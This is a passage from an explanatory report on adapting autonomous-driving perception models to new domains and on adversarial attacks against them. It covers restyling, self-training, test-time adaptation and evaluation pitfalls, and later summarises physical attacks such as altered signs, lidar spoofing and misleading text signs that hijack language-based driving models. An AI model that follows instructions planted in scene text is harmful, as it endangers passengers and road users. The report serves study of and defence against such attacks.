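If cars cover equal areas in both images, β is 0.5, an even blend. If they cover three times as much of the game image as of the other, β is 0.98 and the cars hardly change.

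SegFormer scored 27.5% mIoU when trained on the original game images and 30.9% when trained on the redrawn ones. Another method, Cross-Image Attention, lowered the score to 22.4%, so poor image translation can reduce accuracy. Redrawing took 25 seconds per image, or 37 hours for the full set.

ASTAD's gain of 3.4 points is small compared with the gains from self-training, but ASTAD used only one photograph of the target domain, while DAFormer used 2,975. The single photograph also limits the result because it showed mostly the backs of cars, and Yao and colleagues found that the backs of cars in the game images took on its style more strongly than the fronts.

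### Keeping performance in the old domain

A company that expands from Boston to Seoul still has cars in Boston, so a model that improves in Seoul but gets worse in Boston is of limited use. Unsupervised adaptation also requires someone to drive a car with the right sensors around Seoul before training can begin.

Lim, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *MORDA*, tried to avoid both problems with a simulator. They drove a virtual car through digital copies of three South Korean cities and a highway, built from survey data. To change only the location, they put the car's six cameras and 32-beam lidar in the same positions as on the car that recorded nuScenes, and labeled the data by nuScenes' rules. They trained detectors on nuScenes and the simulated data together, then tested them on real recordings from Korea that were not used in training.

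The camera detector's mAP in Korea rose from 13.4% to 19.7%. Its score on nuScenes, the old domain, did not fall (27.3% before, 27.8% after) because the labelled nuScenes images stayed in the training set. The adaptation needed only about 3,700 simulated frames, compared with 28,000 real ones.

It is less clear whether the Korean streets helped. Lim and colleagues compared their data with three other synthetic datasets, but only on nuScenes. There, SHIFT, which uses invented towns, did almost as well (27.7%). Testing a model trained with SHIFT in Korea would have shown how much the local maps contributed. All the researchers worked for MORAI, the company that makes the simulator.

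### What lidar needs that images do not

Restyling an image changes its colours but not its geometry. A lidar scan is nearly all geometry, so moving its points can change an object's position or size, and the original label may no longer match.

Object size is a particular problem for self-training. The detector that Wang and colleagues trained in Germany found most American cars but drew boxes that were too small. If such a detector generates pseudo-labels, they will have high confidence but also be too small, and training on them reinforces the error. ST3D, a 2021 self-training method for lidar, therefore begins by randomly enlarging and shrinking the labelled source cars, along with the points on them, so that the detector has to infer size from the scan.

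The number of lidar beams also affects adaptation. Engineers can delete beams from a dense scan to imitate a sparse one, but a sparse scan lacks the points needed to imitate a dense one. In the MORDA experiment, the training data came from a 32-beam lidar and the Korean recordings from a 128-beam lidar, so both the sensor and the country changed.

| Lidar detector | Korea, nuScenes only (mAP, %) | Korea, with MORDA (mAP, %) | nuScenes, before and after (mAP, %) |
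|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 12.7 | 14.9 | 34.9 → 35.5 |
| SSN | 18.2 | 23.9 | 48.3 → 48.9 |
| CenterPoint, 0.1 m cells | 0.2 | 18.3 | 56.2 → 57.8 |

CenterPoint was the best of the three detectors in the domain it was trained on, but its performance fell sharply in the new one. Nearly all of its large recovery after adaptation came from cars, whose score rose from 0.7% to 63.4%. Trucks reached only 5.7% and buses 4.3%. Pedestrians stayed at zero, so a planner that relied on this detector would miss people on foot.

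### Adaptation without source data

Sometimes the team adapting a model has the model's weights but not its training data, which may be private, owned by a supplier, or too large to move. Source-free adaptation starts from the trained model and uses only unlabelled images from the target domain.

The usual procedure resembles self-training, but without correctly labelled clear images in each batch or pasted objects with correct labels. The source model labels the foggy photograph, the software keeps the predictions that appear reliable, and the model trains on those. If the model starts to label pedestrians as poles, there are no correct labels in training to counteract the error.

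Adaptation can use several source models to correct one another's errors. *Unsupervised Collaborative Domain Adaptation for Driving Scene Parsing* (2026) adapts to ACDC from two or three models trained on different datasets. Before adaptation, the Cityscapes model scored 42.3% mIoU on ACDC and the BDD100K model 41.7%, but their accuracy differed widely by class. The Cityscapes model scored 52.3% on trains and the BDD100K model 3.9%, while on sky they scored 68.2% and 89.4%, respectively. A method that could identify which model was more reliable for each class would produce better pseudo-labels than either model alone.

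### Changing the model while it drives

Every method above requires engineers to know the target domain in advance. Test-time adaptation instead updates a deployed model using unlabelled data as the model receives it. The drawback is that the model on the road is no longer exactly the one engineers tested.

The mildest form changes only normalisation statistics. Many networks contain layers that rescale each feature x:

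y = γ (x − μ) / σ + β

Batch normalisation subtracts a feature's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ, both measured over the training data, then applies a learned scale γ and shift β. Suppose a feature had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in clear weather, and fog reduces these to 6 and 2. A value of 8 is now well above average, but normalising it with the old statistics gives −0.5, as if it were below average. Recomputing μ and σ from recent images gives +1 and requires no labels. However, the new statistics won't be reliable if the sample is unrepresentative, such as a few frames filled by the side of a bus.

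Entropy minimisation goes further and trains γ and β themselves. For an output that gives probability q to "there is a pedestrian here", the entropy is

H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

If a network assigns probability q to one of two classes, the entropy H of its prediction is highest at q = 0.5 and falls to zero as q approaches 0 or 1. With natural logarithms, H is 0.67 at q = 0.6 and 0.20 at q = 0.95. Tent, a method from 2020, adjusts a network after each batch of test images to lower the entropy of its predictions.

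Confidence is used here as a proxy for correctness because the car has no labels and the two are correlated on familiar data. A network that has learned to separate pedestrians from background gives most examples a probability near 0 or 1. Fog pushes these probabilities towards 0.5. Adjusting γ and β until the probabilities are near 0 or 1 again may undo part of the fog's effect on the features.

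But entropy is symmetrical around q = 0.5, so a real pedestrian scored at q = 0.05 has the same entropy as one scored at q = 0.95. Minimising entropy can therefore push the score of a faint pedestrian from q = 0.4 towards 0, causing the network to miss them. The method reinforces whatever the network already leans towards, and it can also make the scores overconfident.

### P2-TTA

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, add a second signal that does not depend on confidence. An end-to-end driving model predicts where the car will be a moment from now, and a moment later the car knows where it is. Their method, P2-TTA, minimises

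L = L_entropy + λ L_motion, where L_motion = ‖p̂ − p‖²

L_entropy is the average entropy of the perception outputs, p is the car's observed position, and p̂ is the position the model predicts for the same moment when it reprocesses the previous frame. If the model's plan puts the car 4.0 metres ahead and the car has moved 3.6 metres, L_motion is 0.4², or 0.16. The researchers set λ to 1.

After each update, the software limits every changed parameter to within 0.005 of a running average of its recent values. It then reprocesses the previous frame with the new parameters and restores the old ones if L_motion has not fallen.

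Both signals were needed on UniAD, one of the models tested. With the safeguards on, entropy alone reversed 18.9% of the rise in the collision rate but recovered only 1.4% of the lost trajectory accuracy. Motion alone recovered 20.2% of the lost accuracy but made collisions slightly more frequent. Together they recovered 29.5% of the lost accuracy and reversed 34.8% of the rise in the collision rate. Without the rejection step, the collision rate was slightly higher than with no adaptation.

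P2-TTA's updates are small and fast. Fang and colleagues report that they change 0.11% of parameters on average, but the average calculated from their own counts is a tenth of that. In UniAD, for example, P2-TTA changes 30,208 of 131.8 million parameters (0.023%). An update took 19.9 milliseconds on average and 47 milliseconds for UniAD, measured on a data-centre graphics processor rather than a car's computer.

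The main test added severe random noise to nuScenes camera images. In the table, "Recovered" means the share of the performance lost to noise that adaptation restored.

| Model | Trajectory error added by the noise (m) | Recovered | Rise in collision rate from the noise (percentage points) | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 2.01 | 34.3% | 3.52 | 31.3% |
| UniAD | 0.44 | 29.5% | 0.66 | 34.8% |
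| DistillDrive | 0.22 | 18.2% | 0.24 | 12.5% |
| SparseDrive | 0.37 | 26.5% | 1.00 | 45.5% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.20 | 15.0% | 0.21 | 28.6% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.02 | 94.8% | 0.07 | 27.3% |

On average, P2-TTA recovered 36.4% of the lost trajectory accuracy and reversed 30.0% of the rise in collision rate. On a second benchmark, NAVSIM, it recovered 9.3% of the loss in an overall planning score. After adaptation, UniAD's collision rate was still 0.72%, compared with 0.29% on clean data.

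Models that had lost little performance also raise the averages considerably. CoIRL-AD lost 2 centimetres of accuracy and recovered nearly all of it. Without it, the average recovery of trajectory accuracy is 24.7%. In NAVSIM, one model lost one point out of 87 and regained 0.3, which counts as a 30% recovery. Without that model, the average is 5.9%.

The method also helped in conditions other than random noise. It recovered 57.6% of the lost trajectory accuracy in synthetic fog and 26.0% in synthetic snow. It also improved a SparseDrive model trained only in Boston in all three Singapore districts where the researchers tested it, with no artificial damage to the images. In One-North, the model's collision rate fell from 0.45% to 0.25%. Position errors were harder to handle, as one would expect of a method that learns from the car's position. With severe GPS and heading errors, the gain in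 trajectory accuracy disappeared.

In nuScenes, a human had driven the route, and the model under test never controlled the car. The "observed position" was therefore the human's, and the trajectory score measured distance from the human's path. This gave P2-TTA part of the correct answer one frame late, which may be why it reduced errors slightly even on clean images. When a model steers the car itself, the observed position depends on the model's own plan, and a car that accurately follows a bad plan produces no motion error. NAVSIM does roll out the model's planned path, but the other road users do not react to it.

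The tests were also short. The software reset the parameters after every nuScenes scene, which is about 20 seconds of driving, and after every NAVSIM sample, which allowed only one update. The tests therefore cannot show whether small errors build up during an hour of driving in the rain. Adaptation also took time to start. In the scenes that Fang and colleagues broke down by time, the first five frames showed no recovery. At nuScenes' two labelled frames per second, that is about two and a half seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 70 metres.

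In a small closed-loop test, which was closer to real use, five other models drove ten simulated routes in the Bench2Drive benchmark with noisy images. All five got a better driving score with adaptation. TransFuser++ had collisions on four routes instead of seven. SparseDriveV2 still had collisions on eight, and its driving score rose only from 40.6 to 45.3, compared with 82.6 on clean images. Where the researchers had tried several settings, they reported the one with the best score. TCP-traj did better with noise and adaptation than with clean images and no adaptation, which suggests that scores can vary a lot over ten routes.

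## Why do adaptation methods fail outside the conditions they were tuned for?

Adaptation methods that don't use target labels train the model to optimize a substitute for accuracy, such as the similarity of features across domains, agreement with a teacher model's pseudo-labels, or prediction confidence. Each substitute can improve while accuracy in the target domain falls. Engineers can't easily tell when this has happened, because measuring that accuracy requires target labels.

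### A limit on the error in the target domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a model's error rate in a new domain. For a model h that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image crop shows a pedestrian,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

(The full version adds a term for estimating d from a finite number of images, which shrinks as the number grows.)

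The first term, ε_S(h), is the model's error rate in the source domain, which engineers can measure because they have source labels.

The second term depends on d, the distance between the domains that this type of model can detect. Two models of this type may disagree with each other more often in one domain than in the other, and d is twice the largest such difference in rates across all pairs of models. Estimating d needs no labels, because the models' answers are compared only with each other. In practice, researchers approximate d by training a classifier to tell source images from target images, as the domain classifier does in adversarial alignment.

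The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that a single model of a given type can achieve. Measuring it requires target labels. If λ is large, no model of that type does well in both domains, and training on source labels can't be expected to produce a good target model.

Suppose a model is wrong about 2% of source crops, half the distance is 15 percentage points, and λ is 3 points. Its target error is then at most 20%. Perfect alignment removes the 15 points, which would lower the limit to 5% if the other two terms stayed the same. But alignment also changes the model's features, and the best single model using the new features may be much worse than before, which would raise λ above 3 points.

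*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) gives an extreme example in which each input is a single number. In the source domain, inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the correct answer is "yes" for the upper half. In the target domain, they lie between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is "yes" for the lower half. A model that answers "yes" between −0.5 and 1.5 is always right in both domains.

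Adding 1 to every source number and subtracting 1 from every target number aligns the domains. Both sets then fill the range from 0 to 1, and no classifier can tell them apart. But the correct answer is now "yes" for the upper half in one domain and the lower half in the other, so any model is wrong about each number in exactly one domain. Its two error rates therefore add up to 100%, which means λ has risen from 0 to 100%. A model with no source error is wrong about every target number.

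### When objects become more common

Alignment can also fail when a class is more common in one domain than in the other. Suppose pedestrians appear in 10% of the source crops, from a suburb, and in 40% of the target crops, from a city centre. If training gives the features the same distribution in both domains, the model must predict "pedestrian" equally often in both. In each domain, the error rate is at least the difference between the predicted and true shares of pedestrians, so the two error rates sum to at least 30 percentage points.

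If the model is perfect in the suburb, r is 10%. In the city centre, it then finds at most 10 of the 40 pedestrians in every 100 crops.

Zhao and colleagues proved that a version of this limit applies to any method that makes features look the same in both domains. Their formula is looser than direct counting and shows only that the combined error in this example must be at least about 4.6 points. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls such methods "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ between domains.

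Real training never aligns features perfectly, so the damage is usually milder. Zhao and colleagues adapted networks between three datasets of digit images with different label frequencies. In all four experiments they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. Someone with only source labels could not measure target accuracy, so they would keep training past its peak.

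Self-training does not require the two sets of features to match, which may be one reason it has overtaken alignment. *Align and Distill* (Kay, Haucke and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on Foggy Cityscapes, scoring detectors by mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5. Without adaptation, the detector scored 59.1%. Alignment raised this to 61.7%, self-training to 63.7%, and both together to 63.9%.

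### Pseudo-labels that repeat the teacher's mistakes

In self-training, detectors usually keep only the teacher's confident boxes as pseudo-labels, for instance those with confidence above 80%, so the student learns to treat any object the teacher leaves out as background. If the teacher confidently boxes 90% of cars but only 40% of bicycles, the student is taught that one car in ten and six bicycles in ten are background.

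Rare classes are the most likely to lose accuracy because the teacher was trained on the fewest examples of them. This is probably why DAFormer gained so much from sampling them more often during training.

When Kay and colleagues only rescaled and flipped the student's copies of the target images, the adapted detector scored 52.6%, well below the 59.1% of the detector with no adaptation. Adding colour changes raised the score to 59.0%, and erasing parts of the image as well raised it to 63.1%. A student that receives nearly the same image as its teacher probably learns little except the teacher's predictions, including the wrong ones.

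Correct labels from the source domain matter about as much. Leaving source images out of self-training lowered the score from 64.5% to 59.3%, which cancelled nearly all the gain. Source-free and test-time adaptation have to work without those images.

A less drastic remedy is to train the student on the teacher's confidence scores instead of yes-or-no labels, so that a low-confidence bicycle prediction is not treated as certain. This raised the average score only from 63.7% to 64.0%, which is within the variation between runs.

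### Errors that build up during use

Test-time adaptation updates the model repeatedly, so small errors can accumulate. The usual protection, also used in self-training, is a teacher model whose weights are a slow-moving average of the adapting model's. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) examined how long this protection lasts and tested an alternative, a teacher whose weights never change. The experiments used ImageNet-C, a set of everyday photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, run once in the usual way and then 20 times in a row. They also used CCC, a sequence of 7.5 million images without repeats.

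| Training signal | Teacher | ImageNet-C, once (accuracy, %) | ImageNet-C, 20 times (accuracy, %) | CCC (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Student agrees with teacher | Averaged | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Student agrees with teacher | Fixed | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Copies of one image get similar features | Averaged | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Copies of one image get similar features | Fixed | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

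On the usual short test, the averaged teacher looks fine. On CCC, it leaves the model far worse than no adaptation at all.

The averaging formula causes this failure by gradually replacing the original model's weights in the teacher. After n updates, the original model's direct share of the teacher's weights is αⁿ, where α is the fraction of its weights the teacher keeps at each step. With the common setting of 0.999, that share is 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000. A car that updated its model ten times a second would make 5,000 updates in just over eight minutes. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past versions of the student, so the student trains on pseudo-labels that contain its own earlier mistakes.

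Slower averaging only postpones the problem. With α at 0.9999, one method beat the fixed teacher over 20 repetitions but fell far behind it over 100, so a researcher who stopped at 20 would recommend the wrong method for long use.

Sójka and colleagues also measured the share of images that the original model had classified correctly but the adapted model got wrong. This share rose over time in most experiments with averaged teachers, which means the models were forgetting what they had learned. It stayed level with fixed teachers.

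The researchers found the same pattern in pixel labelling on simulated drives in which day gradually turns to night. They repeated the sequence 20 times with CoTTA, the method that introduced averaged teachers to test-time adaptation. CoTTA lost accuracy over time at every learning rate, including its default, except the lowest. Using a fixed teacher largely prevented the loss.

P2-TTA could have the same problem. It stays close to a running average, but Fang and colleagues note that this average also moves, so nothing limits the total distance from the original weights.

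The drawback of a fixed teacher is that its pseudo-labels never improve. With batches of 64 images, using a fixed teacher cut CoTTA's accuracy over the 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C from 52.8% to 35.4%. Over five long tests, average accuracy was 36.4% with no adaptation, 38% to 43% for the four methods with averaged teachers, and 45% to 50% for their versions with fixed teachers. RDumb, a cruder method that resets the model to its original weights from time to time, averaged 53.3%.

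### Small batches and late answers

Recomputing the normalisation statistics from each batch, with no other adaptation, raised average accuracy in the same five tests from 36.4% to 46.4% with batches of 64, but only to 42.1% with batches of 10. On the test that moves from photographs to drawings and other styles, batches of 10 lowered accuracy from 54.7% to 49.6%.

Small batches also make collapse more likely. Sójka and colleagues ran the four averaged-teacher methods on each test with batches of 10 and 64, for a total of 40 combinations. The model ended at least one point below its unadapted accuracy in 21 of them, 13 with batches of 10 and 8 with batches of 64. With fixed teachers, this happened three times, always with batches of 10.

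Cars can't easily supply large, varied batches because their cameras record only a few images at a time, and images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost the same. A car that waited for 64 unrelated images would be adapting to a street it had already left. When Sójka and colleagues sorted test images by class to imitate a stream of similar images, accuracy fell even with fixed teacher models.

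Networks that normalise each image separately avoid the problem with batch statistics, but they can still drift during adaptation. On one such network, the adaptation method PETAL cut accuracy on small damaged images from 67.3% to 24.8%, even though the researchers had used the correct labels to choose its learning rate. On another, a vision transformer, all four methods raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

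A method can also adapt to one image at a time, which removes the need for a batch but takes longer. Sójka and colleagues estimated that one such method, MEMO, would need 972 hours to process the 7.5 million images of CCC, or almost half a second per image. A car at 100 km/h travels 13 metres in that time. *Tempora* (2026) criticises the usual evaluations for ignoring this delay, since a correct answer may arrive too late to be useful.

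### Conditions that nobody collected in advance

Engineers who adapt a model before deployment can prepare it only for conditions they have thought of, and even a thorough list of conditions may leave out some combinations. A model adapted to rainy days and dry nights has not been trained on rainy nights, when wet asphalt reflects headlights.

Pooling the unlabelled images from all conditions can also hide a loss of accuracy in one of them. Suppose 80% of the images were taken in rain and 20% at night. If adaptation raises accuracy by 10 points in rain and lowers it by 8 points at night, average accuracy rises by 6.4 points even though the model has become more dangerous at night.

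*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) compared ten test-time adaptation methods, which are meant to cope with unforeseen conditions, and found that none could handle all the common types of shift, even with the best settings. The results also depended heavily on the model being adapted, so a method that helps one network may not help another.

Accuracy also depends heavily on a method's settings. When Sójka and colleagues multiplied CoTTA's learning rate by ten, its accuracy over the repeated ImageNet-C sequence fell from 52.8% to 4.1%. Neither learning rate is obviously wrong, and a car on the road has no labels for checking which one is more accurate.

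### How evaluation hides these failures

Most research uses the target labels to choose settings, which avoids the problem of choosing them without labels. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 papers on adapting image classifiers. Of the 35 with public code, 33 used target labels in some way to choose the final model. Six papers named a label-free selection method, but the code for five of them used the target labels instead.

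Musgrave and colleagues then re-tested algorithms from 20 papers under equal conditions, still using target labels to choose models. The table compares the best algorithm's lead in papers from 2021 with its lead in the re-test. Each figure is the lead in percentage points of accuracy on the task where it was largest. DANN is the original adversarial alignment method.

| Lead of the best algorithm over | Office-31, reported | Office-31, re-tested | Office-Home, reported | Office-Home, re-tested |
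|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 26.5 | 16.4 | 32.5 | 12.7 |
| DANN | 15.7 | 5.6 | 20.3 | 7.9 |

Averaged over all 12 Office-Home tasks, the best algorithm reached 69.8% and the unadapted model 62.6%. Several algorithms did worse than no adaptation.

Without target labels, choosing a model became the bigger problem. One selection score, soft neighbourhood density, favours models whose features form tight clusters. A model that puts every image into a single cluster therefore scores very well, and on all 11 tasks tested, selecting by this score gave a model no better than random guessing. Another score favours models with confident and varied predictions. On digit images, using it led to a model with 54.1% accuracy when the best candidate had 95.2%.

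Discarding models that had become inaccurate in the source domain helped, but the losses from poor selection were still mostly larger than the differences between algorithms. Some pairings of algorithm and selection score looked safer. The best pairing lost only 1.2 points on average compared with choosing models by target labels, but its algorithm scored slightly below the unadapted model on Office-Home, so there was little improvement for poor selection to reduce.

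For test-time methods, *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) likewise found that choosing settings without labels can change which method performs best. Two of the label-free rules it tested were fairly reliable, but choosing with labels still worked much better.

#### Weak baselines

Musgrave and colleagues tested object and digit classifiers rather than driving models, but Kay and colleagues found similar problems in object detection, partly on street images. Adaptation methods usually come with general training improvements that don't need target images, such as stronger image alterations and averaged weights. Earlier studies applied these improvements to the adapted detector but not to the baseline. When Kay and colleagues added them to the baseline, its score on Foggy Cityscapes rose by 7.2 points, even though it had never trained on a foggy image.

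The researchers then re-implemented five published methods on equal terms. On adaptation from Sim10k, a set of video game images, to Cityscapes, the unadapted detector beat all five, and only the researchers' own method, ALDI++, beat the unadapted detector. On Foggy Cityscapes, ALDI++ came within 0.4 points of a detector trained on foggy labels, while the other methods closed less than half the gap between the unadapted detector and the one trained on foggy labels.

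Even these results are optimistic. Kay and colleagues chose their settings using labels from the target domain, as all earlier work on the task had done, and they describe their scores as an upper bound.

Research on test-time adaptation has also suffered from weak comparisons. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reported that very simple methods, when properly tuned, can match sophisticated ones.

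#### The same few datasets

Foggy Cityscapes is an unusually easy test because only the fog differs between its two domains. The streets, the camera and the frequency of pedestrians stay the same, so the problem in the suburb and city centre example cannot arise. A method may do well on this test and still fail when a company moves its cars to a busier town.

Kay and colleagues found that adaptation methods ranked differently on Foggy Cityscapes, Sim10k and a new dataset of sonar images of fish, which captures real differences between rivers. Researchers still rely on artificially degraded images. For example, *Reward-Guided Semantic Evolution for Test-time Adaptive Object Detection* (2026) tests its method on the densest fog in Foggy Cityscapes and on two general photo collections with 15 artificial corruptions.

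### Would a better network or a few labels do as well?

A company could work on a stronger network instead of on adaptation. In tests by Kay and colleagues, an unadapted detector built on VitDet, a vision transformer, beat every adapted detector built on the older ResNet-50. An unadapted ResNet-50 detector also beat every adapted detector built on the still older VGG. With VitDet, only ALDI++ and MIC improved on the unadapted detector. The accuracy gap between training with and without target labels also shrank as the networks improved, so adaptation had less to recover.

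This comparison dates from 2024, but newer results do not show that foundation models have made adaptation pointless. *MC-PanDA++*, for example, reported gains with DINOv2.

*DESA-TTA* (2026) adapts a pretrained detector during use. It ties the student to the original model and varies how quickly the teacher changes. Like the fixed teacher and the resets, it works partly by limiting how far the model can move from its starting point. The method improved the detector on Foggy Cityscapes and on real drives from BDD100K, with a gain of 4.5 points in low light. On paintings and cartoons, it beat an ordinary averaged teacher by 2 to 4 points.

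Another option is to change the incoming image and leave the model's weights alone. *Test-Time Modification* (2025) uses a generative model to redraw a snowy or dark street to resemble the source domain, then passes the result to the perception model. This made weaker models more robust to weather and night. The method cannot cause drift, because nothing carries over from one image to the next, but the generative model could remove a faint pedestrian along with the snow.

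Engineers can also label a few target images. Ben-David and colleagues analysed training that gives target labels a weight α and source labels the remaining 1 − α. The difference between this weighted error and the true target error is at most

(1 − α) × (½ d(S, T) + λ)

In the earlier example, half the distance was 15 points and λ was 3, so training on source labels alone can leave a difference of up to 18 points. Giving target labels half the weight cuts that limit to 9. Giving them all the weight cuts it to zero, but a model trained on only a few images may learn the peculiarities of those images. The best weight depends on how many labels there are and how far apart the domains are.

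Musgrave and colleagues suggest that the time and money spent on adapting without labels might be better spent on labelling. Hoyer and colleagues cite 3.3 hours to label the pixels of one bad-weather image, so 100 images would take one person about two months. Drawing bounding boxes is much quicker.

A labelled set too small to train on is still useful for testing. With 400 labelled pedestrians, an engineer can estimate a miss rate of 10% to within about 3 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if many of the pedestrians come from the same scenes. If adaptation had doubled the miss rate to 20%, the engineer would find out before putting the model in a car.

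## How do deliberate attacks differ from bad weather, and do they work on real cars?

Robustness to natural shifts such as bad weather concerns a model's average error, while robustness to deliberate attacks concerns its worst-case error. A model that scores 99% under natural shift can still fail completely under attack.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let ℓ be 1 when a model h gives a wrong answer and 0 when it gives a right one. For conditions c that occur with frequency Q on the road, the average loss is

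R_natural = E_(x,y) E_(c∼Q) ℓ(h(c(x)), y)

The worst case replaces the inner average with the largest loss over a permitted set of changes, Δ:

R_adversarial = E_(x,y) max_(δ∈Δ) ℓ(h(δ(x)), y)

Δ might contain every pixel change too small for a person to notice, or every pattern that fits on a shirt. A claim that a model is "adversarially robust" means little unless it specifies Δ.

Suppose 100 pedestrians can each wear any of 100 shirts. Detector A misses each pedestrian in exactly one shirt, so it finds 99% of all the combinations. If an attacker picks the shirts, Detector A finds nobody. Detector B misses five of the pedestrians whatever they wear and always finds the rest, so it does worse than A in ordinary traffic but still finds 95% of pedestrians when an attacker picks the shirts.

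Attackers rarely need to rely on trial and error, because small changes add up when they all push a detector's score the same way. If the score is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by +1 or −1, then randomly raising or lowering every pixel by 0.01 typically moves it by only 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, because most of the changes cancel out. If an attacker instead chooses each change to lower the score, it falls by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. For a pedestrian who scores 5 above the detection threshold, the random changes cause a miss about once in 3.5 million images, while the attack causes one every time. Real networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes roughly as a simple sum would.

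### What an attacker can touch

Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, sort attacks by whether they target the training data, the model or its inputs. Attacks on inputs are the most like bad weather, and they vary in what the attacker tampers with.

In a digital attack, the attacker changes pixel values after the camera has recorded them. This usually requires access to the car's computer or its data connections, and someone with that access may have easier ways to cause a crash. Digital experiments are therefore better evidence about neural networks than about danger on the road. Chi, Msahli and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, judge that defenders usually have the advantage against digital attacks but struggle against physical ones.

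An attacker who alters objects or markings in the scene needs no access to the car, but the change has to work from many distances and angles. Gupta and Passerone describe printed patterns that hid a car from a detector, and posters on the road that made camera-based 3D detectors report objects that weren't there. In another experiment they cite, objects placed near a vehicle made several bird's-eye-view detectors less accurate, apparently because the detectors relied too much on the surroundings.

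Some attacks alter the light, heat or signals that reach a sensor. Sunlight reflected onto a 30 km/h sign made a classifier label it as 80 km/h. Other researchers have used lasers to add false points to lidar scans. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) used light that cameras record but people cannot see. It tested only openly available models, so its results do not show whether a manufacturer's system would fail.

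### From stop signs to cars on sale

Early attacks used stop signs. RP2, a method from 2018, altered a real stop sign so that a classifier labeled it a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. The researchers cropped each frame to the sign, so the classifier did not have to find it, and no car acted on the result. ShapeShifter, from the same year, extended the idea to a detector, which had to find the sign as well as classify it.

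*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. A year later, researchers at the security company McAfee slightly altered a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye read it as 85 mph and sped up. According to Fortune (2020), Mobileye replied that the same change could fool a human driver and that the system was built to assist drivers, not replace them. A McAfee researcher thought real attacks were improbable until cars became fully autonomous.

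Individual successes like these could not show how common the weakness was. To find out, researchers at UC Irvine tested three representative attack designs from the academic literature, including ones that hide a real sign or make a false one appear, on commercial cars. The university calls the study, presented at the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), the first large-scale evaluation of sign recognition in top-selling consumer brands (UC Irvine, 2025).

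Some attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular cars but failed on others. The overall success rate was much lower than the academic results had suggested. One would expect this if an attack exploits the quirks of one network, because manufacturers use different networks and keep them secret.

The researchers also identified a feature of the cars that earlier experiments had left out. Many commercial systems remember a sign after recognising it, typically until the car has passed the place where it stood. Suppose a car records 20 frames of a stop sign as it approaches, and one recognition is enough to store the sign. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames must succeed in all 20, and if the frames were independent, the chance would be

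0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

An attack that creates a false sign in only 10% of frames needs to succeed just once, so if frames were independent, its chance over 20 frames would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real difference between the two attacks is smaller, but memory still makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. A frame-by-frame success rate, the usual measure in earlier papers, would rank the two attacks in the wrong order.

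The effect of a misread sign depends on the car. Possible effects include speeding and unintended emergency braking, according to UC Irvine, but if a car only displays the speed limit, the driver still decides how to respond.

### Do attacked cars drive dangerously?

A detector can fail without the car doing anything dangerous. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection had no effect on a complete system with tracking, planning and control. It also cites an attack in which an altered patch of road surface made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could have reacted. Closed-loop tests show a similar difference between noise and shifted images.

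Simulated driving gives equally mixed results. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested attacks on complete driving systems in CARLA and found that some caused errors in the network's output but not in the car's driving, because other modules, such as GPS-based rules, overrode that output. In *AD2*, attacks on camera images cut driving scores by up to 99%. These attacks imitated electromagnetic interference and blur caused by sound waves, or digitally added ghost objects. Both systems tested, TransFuser and InterFuser, use lidar as well as cameras, so a second sensor was not enough to protect them.

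Physical tests of whole vehicles are rarer and more restricted. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, attacked the lidar of a moving research vehicle that ran Autoware, an open-source driving system. In the test that made objects vanish from the lidar scan, they limited the vehicle to 5 km/h to avoid damage. A licensed driver was in control, and all the experiments took place at night on a private road. These tests were much closer to a real attack than laboratory tests of a stationary sensor, but they did not use a robotaxi company's system.

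Newer driving models that use language can also mistake text in the scene for an instruction. According to The Drive's *Research shows how self-driving AI can be hijacked* (2026), misleading signs succeeded in 81.8% of simulated driving tests. In a hallway, a small robotic car followed a sign telling it to proceed, even though its output included a warning that it might hit an obstacle. None of the tests used a full-size car. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports that the attack worked in good and bad lighting, and that the researchers had not yet tested it in heavy rain.

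### Heat that only the camera can detect

Thermal cameras record heat instead of visible light, so some companies add them to find people at night and in fog. Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues examined three such cameras in *The Heat is On* (NDSS 2026) and found weaknesses in how the cameras process images before any neural network receives them.

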